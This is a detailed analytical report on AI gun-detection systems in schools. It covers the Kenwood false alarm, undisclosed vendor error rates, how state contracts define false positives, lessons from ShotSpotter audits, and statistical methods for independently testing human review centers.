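In Charles County, also in Maryland, Omnilert alerts go only to the security team, which reviews them before involving the police. Jason Stoddard, who runs school security there, told the Banner that "principals are not security experts". His team usually sends the principal a picture afterwards to ask who the student is, and contacts the parents if the object was a toy. Stoddard said the district had had no false positives, though he evidently does not count alerts triggered by toys. Baltimore County's spokesperson pointed out that her district is much larger, and a central team there may well have to handle several alerts at once.

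Sending every alert to everyone can also slow the response to a real attack. Frequent notifications from the emergency system at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, had desensitized staff before a gunman killed 21 people there in 2022, according to *Uvalde school's alert system hampered by poor Wi-Fi and desensitized staff* (Bruggeman, 2022). Those notifications were about police activity near the campus and did not come from gun-detection software, but canceled gun alerts could have the same effect.

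As a compromise, the system could alert the security team first, then automatically alert more people if nobody decides in time. A 45-second limit might save lives in a shooting, but at Kenwood it would probably have run out before the safety staff finished their review, and the principal would have received the alert anyway. The second alert would therefore need to tell people what to do during the review, for example, "Safety staff are reviewing this image. Lock the doors. Call 911 only if you see a weapon yourself."

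### Who may call the police

Baltimore County's protocol makes the safety department responsible for calling the police. No district can or should enforce such a rule strictly, because a principal who sees a man with a rifle in the parking lot must be free to call 911 without asking anyone.

The principal at Kenwood, by contrast, got her information from the alert. She added no new evidence when she passed it on, but the police could easily have mistaken her report for an independent sighting. By 7:23 the officers were responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon", a description that leaves out both the software and the age of the picture, which was 19 minutes old. The students say an officer at the scene mentioned Omnilert only after the search.

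A workable rule would let anyone who has seen a weapon call 911 directly, but have anyone who has seen only an alert call the safety office first. The district now tells administrators to contact its school safety director or the executive director of schools if they have concerns. This should prevent some mistakes if someone answers. The Kenwood principal said she had tried to contact safety staff, but it isn't clear when she tried or why she didn't get through. A single duty number, with a backup if the first person is busy, would be more reliable than calling two executives at seven in the evening.

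*Omnilert*, by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, goes further and recommends that designated reviewers agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That would stop a nervous administrator from reinstating a canceled alert alone, but it would also make a wrong cancellation harder to undo. Reviewers will sometimes dismiss a real gun, and a principal who knows the building may be the first to notice. The rule would not have helped at Kenwood, where the principal did not know the alert had been canceled.

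### Getting the cancellation to every recipient

The district sent the cancellation as a second text message, and nothing on the phone stopped the principal from acting on the first. A better design would change the original alert, so that anyone who followed its link after 7:06 would see "CANCELED" across the picture, with the time and the name of the person who canceled it. Moving staff to the app, as the inspector general recommended, could make this easier, although they can miss a cancellation in an app just as they can in a text thread.

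Deleting the picture would be simpler, but it would prevent anyone from spotting a wrong cancellation and would remove evidence that investigators need later.

The system could also require every recipient to acknowledge the cancellation, and have someone phone those who don't. That would probably have worked at Kenwood, where there were 11 minutes to phone at most a few people. Over thousands of alerts, though, people would learn to acknowledge cancellations without reading them. Requiring an acknowledgment only from people who have opened the alert makes more sense, because they are the ones who might act on it.

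None of this reaches someone who received a forwarded copy. If the principal sent a screenshot, as the students allege, later messages could not update the picture the resource officer had. Omnilert could print the time of the alert on the image itself, with a warning to check the alert's status before acting. A screenshot would then include the warning, unless the sender had zoomed in and cropped it out.

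### Whether police check before they arrive

The last chance to stop the response was in the six minutes between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival. The students' lawyers recommend that dispatchers verify an alert's status before they send anyone. This would prevent most responses to canceled alerts, but if the gun were real, officers would lose a minute or more while the dispatcher waited for an answer. Sending officers at once and checking the alert while they are on the way causes almost no delay. Dispatchers in Oviedo did this when they worked out that the reported rifle at Lawton Chiles was probably an instrument.

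If a dispatcher checks the call while officers are on their way, they may reach the school before the correction reaches them. The dispatcher could also match the call to the wrong alert. A cancellation at 7:06 does not rule out a gun at 7:17, and a second caller may be reporting a different person. To be sure that a call is about the canceled alert, the dispatcher needs to know which camera took the picture and when, and whether the caller has seen anything firsthand.

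The lawyers' proposal to log cancellations automatically in the dispatch system would make the check much faster, but it would require a connection between the school's software and the police department's that both agencies would have to maintain. Baltimore County could start with a phone call to the dispatch center, because a police facilitator takes part in the review. If the facilitator had called after canceling the Kenwood alert, the dispatch center could have had the cancellation on record about ten minutes before the precinct got the call.

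## What error rates companies, contracts and public records disclose

The clarinet, ditch and bag of chips cases became public because a school locked down or police arrived. They prove that reviewers make mistakes, but calculating an error rate requires knowing how many alerts a company sent, how many were wrong, and how many guns it missed. ZeroEyes does not publish these figures. Its head of sales, JT Wilkins, acknowledged that false alarms happen, and the company said the number of them isn't one "that we put out there", according to KCUR's *Kansas wants to use AI to spot guns in schools* (2025).

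Virgil Peck, a Republican state senator in Kansas, told KCUR he suspected that ZeroEyes has the number and won't share it, though he admitted he couldn't prove this. He is probably right about the false alarms that customers report back, since the company says its staff study false positives to improve the software. Missed guns are harder to count because no picture reaches an analyst when the software doesn't detect a gun, so the company may not know how many it has missed.

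### A thousand confirmed guns

In January 2026, ZeroEyes announced more than 1,000 "verified alerts of confirmed gun detections" since 2023, in a release that Police Magazine carried. That is about one gun a day and good evidence that the system can find real guns. But the count is consistent with almost any error rate, because it doesn't include false alarms or missed guns. If the company also sent 50 false alarms, 95% of its alerts would have been correct, but with 4,000 false alarms, only 20% would have been. If it missed 20 guns, it would have caught 98% of them, but if it missed 1,000, it would have caught half.

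Many of the guns may also have posed no threat. Brian Graham, superintendent of the Grand Island schools near Buffalo, New York, told KCUR after three years of using ZeroEyes that "it works". His examples were guns on school police officers, including a black gun in front of a black jacket, and toy guns that the analysts recognized as fake. These are successes, and the toys are some evidence that analysts can tell look-alikes from guns. But a police officer's gun can count toward the total even if nobody needed help, and Graham has no way of knowing about guns the system missed.

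The total is also hard to reconcile with *Guns In Plain Sight*, which by July had counted more than twice as many guns for 2025 alone. Perhaps the smaller total covers only cases where someone at the scene confirmed the gun.

Dividing these counts by the 15 or so customer notifications a day that ZeroEyes reported for 2026 does not give a sound estimate of precision, because the counts come from different years and the notifications may cover more than guns. One gun a day would mean that about 6% of notifications were right, while the 11 a day in *Guns In Plain Sight* would mean more than 70%. ZeroEyes could allow a sound estimate by publishing, for one year, how many gun alerts it sent and how many of them led to a real gun.

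### "Zero" false positives, or fewer

ZeroEyes promises "zero false positives" on one undated version of its operations-center page, but a single false alarm, such as the one at Brazoswood High School, disproves this. On the other version, also undated, the company claims only that review "minimizes" false positives, which is almost impossible to disprove without a number. Analysts could make that claim whether they cut 10,000 false detections to 500 or to five.

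Co-founder Sam Alaimo's statement that most customers have never received a false positive is more informative, because it sets a loose upper limit on the number of false alarms. If false alarms fall on customers at random, the chance that a customer gets none is e^(−m), where m is the average number per customer. That chance is above one half only if m is below about 0.69, so a company with 1,000 customers could have sent at most about 690 false alarms.

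However, false alarms aren't spread randomly among customers. A school with a camera facing a shadowy ditch, or with a busy theater program, will probably get more than most. If 499 of the 1,000 customers received ten false alarms each, the total would be 4,990 and Alaimo's statement would still be true. Fast growth also makes the statement more likely to be true, since a customer that signed up last month has had little time to receive a false alarm.

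### The Seminole County records request

Feathers asked the Seminole County schools in Florida, the district where the clarinet alert took place, for their ZeroEyes contract and for totals that the company doesn't publish. He requested counts, by month if possible, of the scans the system had made, the weapons it had correctly identified, the harmless objects it had mistaken for weapons, and the weapons it had missed. The district sent the contract but said it had none of the data.

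Feathers then quoted to the district the contract's "reasonable cause" clause, which requires operators to log the images they reject. He argued that the number of flagged images and the number of alerts would satisfy his request, and asked the district to keep processing it.

Gregg Johnson, a lawyer for the school board, answered that the district did not keep counts of detections. He wrote that it did keep the alerts, but that Florida law exempted them from disclosure because they could reveal the school security system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. Feathers asked what information in the alerts was sensitive and offered to accept only the metadata of the alert emails, such as dates, subject lines and recipients. Johnson replied that the alerts contained camera images and an analysis of what they showed, and said he would look into the metadata.

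After a search, he reported that the district had only one alert on its servers, a notification from October 2023, and attached its metadata. The district did not have the others because ZeroEyes sends weapon alerts directly to law enforcement. This seems to conflict with his earlier statement that the district kept the alerts, though he may have said that before anyone had looked.

ZeroEyes could have sent dozens of alerts straight to the police, so the single notification doesn't mean that it sent only one. The exchange also doesn't suggest that ZeroEyes broke the contract, because the clause requires the operator to log rejected images but doesn't require the company to give the log to the district. The log may well contain the figures Feathers wanted, except those on missed guns. He and the district never settled whether Florida's records law applies to a log that only the contractor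 holds.

Peck complained in Kansas that the vendor would not share its error rate with the public. Seminole County kept only one alert, so it could not check its vendor's accuracy from its own records, even privately. It could have asked ZeroEyes for the totals, but nothing in the correspondence suggests that it did.

Johnson's security argument is reasonable for the pictures, which show where cameras are and what they can see, but it is much weaker for an annual total. An attacker who knew that a large district had received 12 alerts in a year, and that three of them showed guns, would learn almost nothing about any particular hallway.

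Even a full reply might have been hard to interpret, because Feathers defined a false positive as an event in which "the system" identified a harmless object as a weapon. If "the system" means the software alone, the total includes every harmless object that analysts rejected and could run into the thousands. If it means the software together with the analysts, the total includes only false alarms that analysts approved.

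### Baltimore County's thousands of alerts

Maryland's inspector general for education obtained a rough total. According to The Baltimore Banner, Baltimore County's staff had received thousands of alerts since the district bought Omnilert's system in 2023, and fewer than 1% required notifying the police. That is the closest publicly available number to an error rate for a system with human reviewers. What it shows about Omnilert's reviewers depends on whether they had already approved those alerts.

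If they had, more than 99% of the pictures they passed on did not need a police response; otherwise, the figure applies only to the software.

Omnilert's staff reviewed the Kenwood picture, and Matthews described such screening as normal procedure in the county. But Omnilert also sells unverified alerts. In announcing the county contract, it wrote that its "AI-powered gun detection solution" could verify detections within seconds, without making clear whether a person or more software would do so. Baltimore County Public Schools described only its own staff's review.

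Something seems to have filtered the detections before the district received them as alerts. Technical.ly's old figure for ZeroEyes was about one false positive per camera every three weeks. At that rate, the county's 9,500 cameras would produce about 450 a day, or more than 300,000 in two years, but the district received only thousands of alerts. Omnilert's newer software may flag fewer harmless objects, but human review would also explain the gap.

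Most of the alerts had therefore probably passed Omnilert's review, although no public source shows that all of them had. Even if Omnilert's staff reviewed only a third of the alerts, and that third included every alert that needed police, fewer than 3% of the reviewed alerts would have needed police.

This is still not the same as precision, because an alert that showed a police officer's drawn gun would be correct but would not require a call to the police. More than 1% of the alerts could therefore have shown real guns. The district could also have validated an alert that turned out to show a toy. "Notifying the police" must mean asking them to respond, because ten of the 15 people who received the Kenwood alert already worked for the county police.

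A low share of alerts leading to police calls is also acceptable if the district wanted Omnilert's reviewers to pass doubtful images on for it to judge. But a district without a second team of reviewers could not safely treat every such alert as a confirmed gun.

The Kenwood students' lawsuit may produce better numbers. Eberhart noted that it raises questions about the technology's accuracy. If the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, the students' lawyers could ask Omnilert how many pictures its staff rejected and forwarded.

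### What Utah's contract calls a false positive

States that pay for gun detection can demand error rates in the contract. Utah hired Aegix Global to supply schools with detection software from December 2023 to June 2025 for up to $3 million. The software was probably ZeroEyes', since ZeroEyes appeared to be the only firm that qualified under Utah's law, according to a report carried by the Kansas radio station KMAN (2024).

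The contract's six requirements reflect the law's influence. The Utah State Board of Education required software developed in the United States, a patent, a federal anti-terrorism designation, compatibility with existing cameras, an operations center with "highly trained analysts", and successful use elsewhere. The scope of work sets no minimum for guns found and no maximum for false alarms. Most of the requirements concern the vendor's credentials, which are much easier for a state to check than the vendor's accuracy but don't show how often the analysts are wrong.

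The contract defines true and false positives unusually, by what the operations center decides an image shows. The image is a "true positive" if the center's analyst decides that it shows a firearm, and a "false positive" otherwise. True positives go into a log for the school and the police. The contract does not provide for changing the label after someone finds out what the object was, so the clarinet would be a true positive under these definitions.

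Utah can ask for data on false positives, but by this definition it would get the number of pictures that analysts rejected, not the number of alerts that were wrong. Adding the rejected pictures to the number of alerts would give the total number of raw detections, which ZeroEyes has never clearly published.

The routine reports have the same gap. They must list the time, place and weapon type of each detection, the action taken, the number of detections and any trends, but they do not have to include what the police found. The board wrote that it was "vital" to show that the software makes schools safer, yet a school could fill in every required field for a false alarm without anyone noticing that it was false.

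The vendor also deletes rejected images within 30 days unless the customer asks for a different period. This protects students' privacy, since nearly all the images show people doing nothing wrong. But it also removes the only direct evidence of guns that analysts rejected by mistake, so anyone who wants to measure the hit rate has about a month to examine the images.

On paper, the state can audit Aegix's records and sites and interview its employees, and Aegix must include similar rights in any subcontract. If ZeroEyes is a subcontractor, these terms should let the state question the company's analysts, which Feathers could not do in Florida.

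Utah could even enforce an accuracy promise that the scope of work leaves out. Under the board's standard terms, Aegix guarantees that the product will perform "according to all specific claims" in its bid. If the bid promised zero false positives, one false alarm would arguably breach the warranty. Aegix would normally have ten days to fix the problem, after which the state could end the contract or demand a refund. To use these remedies, the state would have to check the alerts against what the police found.

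### Kansas's 90% and 5%

Kansas asked for numbers. Governor Laura Kelly vetoed the state's 2024 program, which relied on credentials that only ZeroEyes held. In 2025 the legislature set aside $10 million and opened the contract to competition. Kaminski (2026) reported in *Kobach opens up funding for AI gun detection software* that ZeroEyes beat companies from Wichita and from Springfield, Missouri.

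Kansas's request for bids required a true positive rate of at least 90% for visible, unholstered guns and no more than 5% false positives, according to The Sentinel's *AI gun detection software coming to Kansas schools* (2025). The final contract apparently kept both figures, since ZeroEyes's news page summarizes a January 2026 Topeka Capital-Journal article as saying that the system "must achieve 90% true positive and 5% false positive rates".

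Neither The Sentinel nor ZeroEyes explains what each percentage is a share of, who measures it, or what happens if the company falls short.

In statistics, the true positive rate is the share of real guns that the system finds, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless things that it mistakes for guns. The second definition is unclear for a school camera because there is no natural way to count harmless things. The count could include every video frame without a gun, or every harmless object that the software flags. People also often use "5% false positives" loosely to mean that 5% of alerts are wrong.

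In the earlier example with a loose threshold, the software flagged 50 real guns and 99,950 harmless objects. If analysts confirm 45 of the guns, the 5% limit could permit any of the following.

| What the 5% is a share of | False alarms allowed | Share of alerts that show a gun |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts sent to customers | 2 | 96% |
| Harmless raw detections | 4,997 | 0.9% |
| Harmless video frames | No practical limit | Could be under 0.1% |

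The first version is a demanding promise, and schools that saw only two false alarms for every 45 guns would probably be delighted. The second would make the system useless. The third is a very weak promise, because a camera that the software reads ten times a second produces 864,000 frames a day, and a 5% limit would allow 43,200 of them to be mistaken.

The second version looks no better when applied to Kansas. *Kansas looking at three bidders for $10 million contract* (Carpenter, 2025) reports that ZeroEyes' chief strategy officer told lawmakers in 2024 that the company could cover 1,300 school buildings with two dozen cameras each, or 31,200 cameras in total. If each camera produced one harmless raw detection every three weeks, analysts would see about 1,500 a day. If they confirmed 5%, Kansas schools would get about 74 false alarms a day, or one per building every two and a half weeks.

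A 5% limit would make even less sense under Utah's definition, which counts every picture an analyst rejects as a false positive. Analysts could then reject no more than 5% of what the software flags. They would far exceed the limit if they correctly rejected 99,900 umbrellas and shadows, but would have a false positive rate of zero if they approved every picture. Kansas presumably did not intend this, but its contract would need to define "false positive" differently to rule it out.

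The 90% requirement is also ambiguous, because it could apply to all guns visible on camera or only to those the software flagged. In the same example, the software flagged 50 of the 52 guns that passed the cameras, so analysts would have to confirm 47 under the first reading and 45 under the second. The difference grows when the software misses more guns. If it flagged only 26 of the 52 and analysts confirmed 24, the company could report confirming 92% of flagged guns even though it had confirmed fewer than half of those on camera.

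The phrase "visible, unholstered guns" suggests that Kansas meant all such guns, including any the software missed. That is the better requirement, but nobody can check it from ordinary records, because missed guns are not in the log.

The two percentages are more likely to have different denominators than to both be shares of alerts. If both were shares of alerts, a 5% limit on false alerts would mean at least 95% were true, making a separate 90% minimum pointless unless some alerts counted as neither true nor false. Toys could be that third category, since ZeroEyes already reports them separately, but then a school could get many alerts about Nerf guns without affecting either rate.

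A small number of guns would also make the 90% figure unreliable. Suppose ten guns appear on Kansas school cameras during a test period and the company's system must detect at least nine. A system that detects 80% of guns on average would still have a 38% chance of passing, and one that detects 95% would have a 9% chance of failing. With 100 guns, the weaker system would almost certainly fail, but Kansas schools may not see 100 visible guns in a year unless the state counts those carried by police officers.

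The Sentinel questioned how ZeroEyes could meet a limit on false positives when it won't say how common they are. The company could still give Kansas the figures in confidence, and bidding on such a contract may even push it to measure more carefully. But if ZeroEyes measures its own performance and treats its analysts' decisions as the correct answers, as Utah's definitions do, every alert they confirm will automatically count as correct. Kansas would need to record what police or school staff found after each alert.

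Kansas's request for bids allowed 60 seconds to validate a detection and another 60 to deliver the alert. When the state opened the program, NewsTalk KZRG's *Kansas launches 'Safe and Secure Firearm Detection Program' for public schools* (2026) repeated ZeroEyes' claim that alerts can go out in as little as three to five seconds. The state's longer limit is sensible because it would give an analyst time to check another camera before deciding whether an object is a rifle or a clarinet. But the company has no contractual reason to use that time unless the limit on false positives is strict.

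The state had little time to enforce any of these terms. State law required the system to be operating by the end of February 2026, but ZeroEyes's summary of the contract gives May 31 as the deadline for full deployment. The Sentinel reported that state funding would end with the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on June 30 in Kansas. Some districts may have started earlier, and MyChesCo's *ZeroEyes Expands School Security Reach With Kansas Deployment* describes one in Wamego that bought the system with a state grant. But if ZeroEyes took until May 31, the state could measure the complete system for only one month before the funding ended, when most students would have been on summer vacation.

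## How to test a review center from outside

Kansas cannot enforce an error rate that only its vendor measures, and no outsider appears to have tested a camera review center. But city auditors have examined a similar business, gunshot detection, in which software picks out loud noises from street microphones and staff listen to them and decide whether to alert the police. The auditors could check thousands of those decisions against what police found at the scene.

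### How ShotSpotter staff review a sound

SoundThinking sells a gunshot detector called ShotSpotter to more than 140 cities. *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (Max, 2023) describes how it works. Max runs the forensic science division of the public defender's office in Cook County, Illinois, which has fought ShotSpotter evidence in court, so he is not neutral. The company mounts 15 to 20 microphones per square mile on light poles and similar structures. Software classifies each sudden noise and estimates its location by comparing when the sound reached each microphone. A reviewer then listens to the recording and can overrule the software, whether or not it classified the noise as gunfire.

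Reviewers have less than a minute to assess a sound. The Associated Press obtained their confidential 19-page manual, which lists factors such as whether the sound has the cadence of gunfire and whether its pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree". Another factor is "100% certainty of gunfire in reviewer's mind". As written, that standard is much stricter than the "fraction of a doubt" that ZeroEyes cites, although compelling audio may override the other factors.

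The company has said it likes to hire former soldiers, police officers and musicians. According to Max, it advertised for people with a year of professional experience, "preferably in a call center", and new reviewers get two to six weeks of mentoring.

A reviewer's decision can change the evidence that reaches prosecutors. In a 2020 Chicago murder case, gunshot detection software classified a noise as a firecracker with 98% confidence, and a reviewer quickly relabeled it as a gunshot. The reviewer may have been right about the sound, since a man had been shot. The defendant, Michael Williams, spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for lack of evidence.

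It is unclear how often reviewers overrule the software. The company told the Associated Press in 2021 that its reviewers disagreed with the software about 10% of the time. But Max cites a letter to a Chicago city committee showing that over 11 months of 2021, reviewers rejected 94% of the Chicago sounds that the software had classified as gunfire (648,332 of 691,392). Both figures can be true only if the 10% is a share of at least 6.5 million sounds, most of which the software had presumably already labeled harmless.

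Max argues that either the software is highly inaccurate or the reviewers are wrongly changing accurate results. The first explanation is much more likely, and it is less damning if the company built the software to flag too much. The reviewers clearly spared Chicago's police a huge number of pointless trips, but their rejections do not show whether the other 43,060 sounds were gunfire.

### What police found after the alerts

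In *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology*, the Chicago Office of Inspector General (2021) examined all 50,176 alerts that ShotSpotter had confirmed and the city had dispatched between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them and found evidence of a gun-related crime in 4,556, or 10.9% of the alerts with a recorded outcome. The office's summary gives 9.1%, which is the share of all 50,176 alerts and in effect counts a missing record as a failure to find evidence.

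The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* (2024) gives a more useful breakdown of ShotSpotter alerts. Across eight sampled months in 2022 and 2023, police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts as shootings. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts, confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), ruled out gunfire in 47 (5%), and could not tell whether there had been gunfire in the other 771 (82%). They spent about 427 hours on the alerts they did not confirm. But nobody had called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings, so the police might not have come without ShotSpotter.

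The auditors did not pick their months at random, so their percentages may not apply to other periods. A later analysis suggests the percentages were fairly typical. Brooklyn Defender Services, a public defender organization, obtained records of about 62,000 New York alerts from a nine-year period and found that police had confirmed 16%, according to The Record's *Police records show ShotSpotter is wildly inaccurate in New York City*. Officers recovered guns after 0.8% of the alerts.

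An alert can still be correct when police find no evidence of a shooting. A shooter can miss everyone, pick up the casings, or use a revolver, which doesn't eject them. The New York police told the auditors that their count includes only what officers find at the scene and that later evidence may confirm more shootings. SoundThinking (2024) called the audit's conclusions misinformed and, according to Smart Cities Dive, complained that the auditors had focused on the wrong metrics. Even Max accepts that finding no evidence of a gun crime for 89% of Chicago alerts does not mean the false positive rate was 89%.

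This reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the alerts were accurate. The share of June 2023 alerts that were right could be anywhere from 13%, if none of the 771 unresolved alerts were gunfire, to 95%, if all of them were, and police records alone cannot narrow that range.

The reviewers' error rate is similarly uncertain. If all the sounds that Chicago's reviewers confirmed in 2021 were gunfire, their false-confirmation rate was zero. If only 10.9% were, they wrongly confirmed about 38,400 of 687,000 harmless sounds, or 5.6%. The calculation is rough because the two sets of figures cover different months, and it assumes that the reviewers rejected no real gunfire. No one can calculate even a rough range for ZeroEyes.

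SoundThinking claims 97% accuracy, and an analytics firm it hired has endorsed that figure. Max points out that the firm counted only errors that customers had reported and the company had then investigated. An alert that no customer reported as an error therefore counted as correct. Chicago sent only 27 error reports in 2020.

Comparing alerts on July 4 with alerts on ordinary days could narrow the range for the share that are false. Brooklyn Defender Services found that alerts rose by more than 200% on July 4. If gunfire did not increase that day, about two thirds of the alerts must have been false. Some people do fire guns to celebrate, so the true share is probably lower, but reviewers likely confirmed many fireworks as gunfire.

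The alerts can also be compared with 911 calls about gunfire. If police found evidence after 40% of those calls but only 13% of the alerts, lost casings would not explain the gap well, unless people mostly call when somebody has been hit. The Chicago Justice Project, an advocacy group, is asking 142 police agencies for records of both.

### What San Jose learned by publishing its results

San Jose, California, appears to be the only city that requires its police to disclose accuracy data for gunshot detection, according to Wired's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot-Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling* (2024). In 2023 the city began testing a detector from Flock Safety, which sent 123 alerts in the first four months. Police confirmed 50% of them as gunfire and 34% as false. After Flock recalibrated its sensors that July, police confirmed 81% of alerts as gunfire and 7% as false, and could not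 determine the cause of the remaining 12%.

It is unclear whether people reviewed Flock's alerts before the police received them, so these results are not evidence for or against human review. They do show the value of disclosure, since San Jose's police reached a conclusion about most alerts and residents could see that the system had improved. But the percentages leave out missed shootings, and Flock could have reduced false alarms partly by making its detector less sensitive.

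Most buyers have much less evidence. Phoenix renewed a $6 million gunshot-detection contract in December 2026, although Buchanan noted that there is limited data to show the technology works (*Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, 2026).

### What carries over to cameras

A camera tester should be able to leave far fewer alerts unresolved than New York's police did. A second listener may be as unsure about a gunshot recording as the first. Robert Maher, a gunshot-acoustics expert who read ShotSpotter's manual, said of some recordings that "you can convince yourself it is a gunshot". A camera alert, by contrast, comes with an image that anyone can re-examine, usually with video from before and after, and often with a person who can be found and asked about the object. People soon learned what the objects were at Lawton Chiles, Brazoswood and Kenwood.

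The percentages from gunshot detection do not apply to camera centers. Chicago's reviewers confirmed 6% of the sounds that the software called gunfire, but real guns may make up well under 0.1% of a camera center's raw detections. When real guns are rarer, a larger share of the alerts that reviewers send will be false, even if the reviewers are equally skilled.

In both businesses, however, reviewers have very little time, and their employer probably loses more from a missed shooting than from a false alarm.

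### Keeping every detection and decision

The proposed test of a review center starts with a complete log. For about 90 days, the center should keep every raw detection, the software's confidence score, the analyst's decision, and the time of each step. It should also log any change to the software or its threshold, since either would change the mix of pictures analysts see.

Ninety days of pictures would fit on one ordinary hard drive. They would take up about 2.2 terabytes, assuming 200 kilobytes per picture and 124,000 pictures a day, the highest estimate of ZeroEyes' workload. Utah's default of deleting rejected images within 30 days would have to change for the length of the test.

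The testers also need their own count of detections, because a vendor could accidentally or deliberately leave out pictures that make it look bad. If the software runs on the customer's server, as IntelliSee's does, that server can count the detections it sends, and the total should match the vendor's log.

### Having outsiders judge the pictures

Independent reviewers should judge every alert the center confirmed and a sample of those it rejected, without knowing which are which. They should see the whole frame without the box the software draws around the suspected gun, along with the surrounding video, and have as much time as they need. They may miss a small pistol without the box, so after they answer, the testers should point to the spot and ask again.

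Two people should judge each picture separately. In a fingerprint study that Max cites, groups of examiners disagreed 45% of the time on the harder samples. If two unhurried reviewers disagree about a picture, and no police outcome settles it, the testers should count it as unclear rather than as the analyst's mistake.

Outside reviewers would learn little about missed guns from a random sample of rejected pictures. In the earlier invented example, analysts rejected 99,901 pictures, one of which showed a gun, so a random sample of 1,000 would have a 1% chance of including it. The reviewers should instead check every rejected picture that had a high confidence score or took the analyst unusually long to judge, plus a small random sample of the rest.

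Testers can use the same log to check whether the analysts do better than the software would alone. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic voice-recognition scientist, raised this question about ShotSpotter with the Associated Press after a study he worked on found that a voice-recognition system outperformed every human listener. In the invented example, analysts sent 99 alerts, 49 of which showed guns. Testers could count the guns in the 99 pictures with the highest software scores. If they found 30, the analysts would have caught 19 more guns with the same number of alerts. If they found 48, the analysts would have added almost no accuracy, and a stricter software threshold would have done nearly as well for much less money. Human confirmation would then mainly make the alerts more believable.

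### Slipping known images into the queue

Nobody investigates most of the pictures that analysts reject, so testers need pictures whose contents they already know. They should slip these into the live queue, some with guns and some without, so that analysts treat them as real. People take more care when they know someone is testing them. Max describes two studies from the 1970s in which drug-testing laboratories missed more positive samples in blind tests than in announced ones.

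Blind testing has worked elsewhere. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, gives its examiners mock cases that look like real ones. Researchers testing another gunshot detector in Virginia set off firecrackers to see whether the system would report them as gunfire. SoundThinking's own live-fire test measured missed gunfire but not false alarms.

The harmless test pictures should mostly be old raw detections that outside reviewers have already checked, because staged photographs of umbrellas may be too easy. The gun pictures should include partly hidden pistols and poorly lit scenes, as well as rifles in bright corridors. Testers should also keep the gun pictures rare, since analysts may behave differently if guns appear every hour.

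Testing a review center with gun pictures must never send police to a real school. The safest method is to set up a fictional customer whose contact list leads only to the testers, and to play recorded video into its account. The analyst can then confirm the alert and make the phone calls while the testers time the whole process. Analysts may also call 911 themselves, so the testers need to give the local dispatch center the fictional address in advance and should test that arrangement with a harmless message before using any gun pictures.

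### How many test pictures are enough

Suppose analysts wrongly confirm a share f of harmless pictures. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that they judge n harmless test pictures without an error is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

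If a center reviews 1,000 pictures without a mistake, f could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 300 false alarms per 100,000 harmless detections. Showing that f is no higher than 0.05%, the rate in the earlier example, takes about 6,000 pictures without a mistake. With one mistake, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7.

| Highest f the test should allow | False alarms per 100,000 harmless detections | Pictures needed with no mistakes | Pictures needed with one mistake |
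|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 300 | 470 |
| 0.3% | 300 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| 0.05% | 50 | 6,000 | 9,500 |
| 0.005% | 5 | 60,000 | 95,000 |

A good center can easily fail a test that allows no mistakes. If its true error rate is 0.02%, it has only a 30% chance of getting through 6,000 pictures without one. The buyer should therefore decide beforehand how many pictures to use and how many mistakes to allow, and publish both, so that the vendor can't repeat the test until it gets a clean run. The pictures also need to be varied, because fifty frames of the same umbrella test little more than one frame does. The testers should spread the pictures across analysts and shifts.

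Testing more of the difficult pictures makes the estimate much more precise. In the earlier example, look-alikes made up 1% of harmless detections, and analysts wrongly confirmed 5% of them. A random sample of 6,000 harmless pictures would include about 60 look-alikes and lead to about three mistakes. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 150 false alarms per 100,000 harmless pictures. If the testers used 600 look-alikes instead, they would see about 30 mistakes and could narrow the range for false alarms from look-alikes to between 30 and 70 per 100,000. They would need the log to know how common look-alikes are, and they would still have to check the confirmed alerts for mistakes on easier pictures.

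For false alarms, the log may provide the largest sample. A center that receives 10,000 raw detections a day handles 900,000 in 90 days. If follow-up shows that 90 confirmed alerts were false, f is about 0.01%, with a fairly small margin of error. This estimate works only if few alerts remain unresolved.

Testers can't estimate the hit rate from the log in the same way, so the planted gun pictures matter most. If testers plant 300 gun pictures and analysts confirm them all, the upper limit for the analysts' miss rate is 1% by the 3/n rule. If analysts miss six, their true miss rate is probably between 0.7% and 4.3%. These figures apply only to guns that the software has already flagged. To find out how many guns the software misses, testers have to carry unloaded guns or replicas past cameras in a closed building.

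### Measuring the effect of the software's box

Testers can measure automation bias by showing analysts the same pictures with or without the software's box, choosing at random who sees which version. Analysts would notice a missing box in the live queue, so the test has to be a separate, announced session. They may take more care than usual, but that should affect both versions about equally. The session would test working analysts on their own task, which most of the automation-bias experiments did not do.

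The difference may be small. Suppose analysts wrongly confirm 5% of look-alikes with the box and 3% without it. With 600 judgments of each version, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Testers would need about 1,500 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The tests must also include guns. If the box raises the false confirmation rate from 3% to 5% but also raises the hit rate on hard-to-see guns from 85% to 95%, a school might reasonably want to keep it. If it raises only the false confirmation rate, the vendor should hide the box until the analyst has answered.

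### Recording times and outcomes

The vendor should report the median time and the time that the slowest 5% of alerts exceed, both measured from when the camera captures the image to when the school or police receive the message. An average can mislead because, if 94 alerts take four seconds each and six take two minutes each, it is about 11 seconds, even though no alert took about that long. Testers should report busy periods separately and measure how long cancellations take to reach officers, since a cancellation at Kenwood did not reach them.

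The New York auditors timed several steps separately. In June 2023, ShotSpotter took an average of 43 seconds to send an alert after a sound. Dispatch took another 50 seconds, and officers took three more minutes to arrive. Detection and review therefore took about a sixth of the total time. In a similar camera system, spending five more seconds watching a video would barely delay the police, but it could matter to a teacher locking a door.

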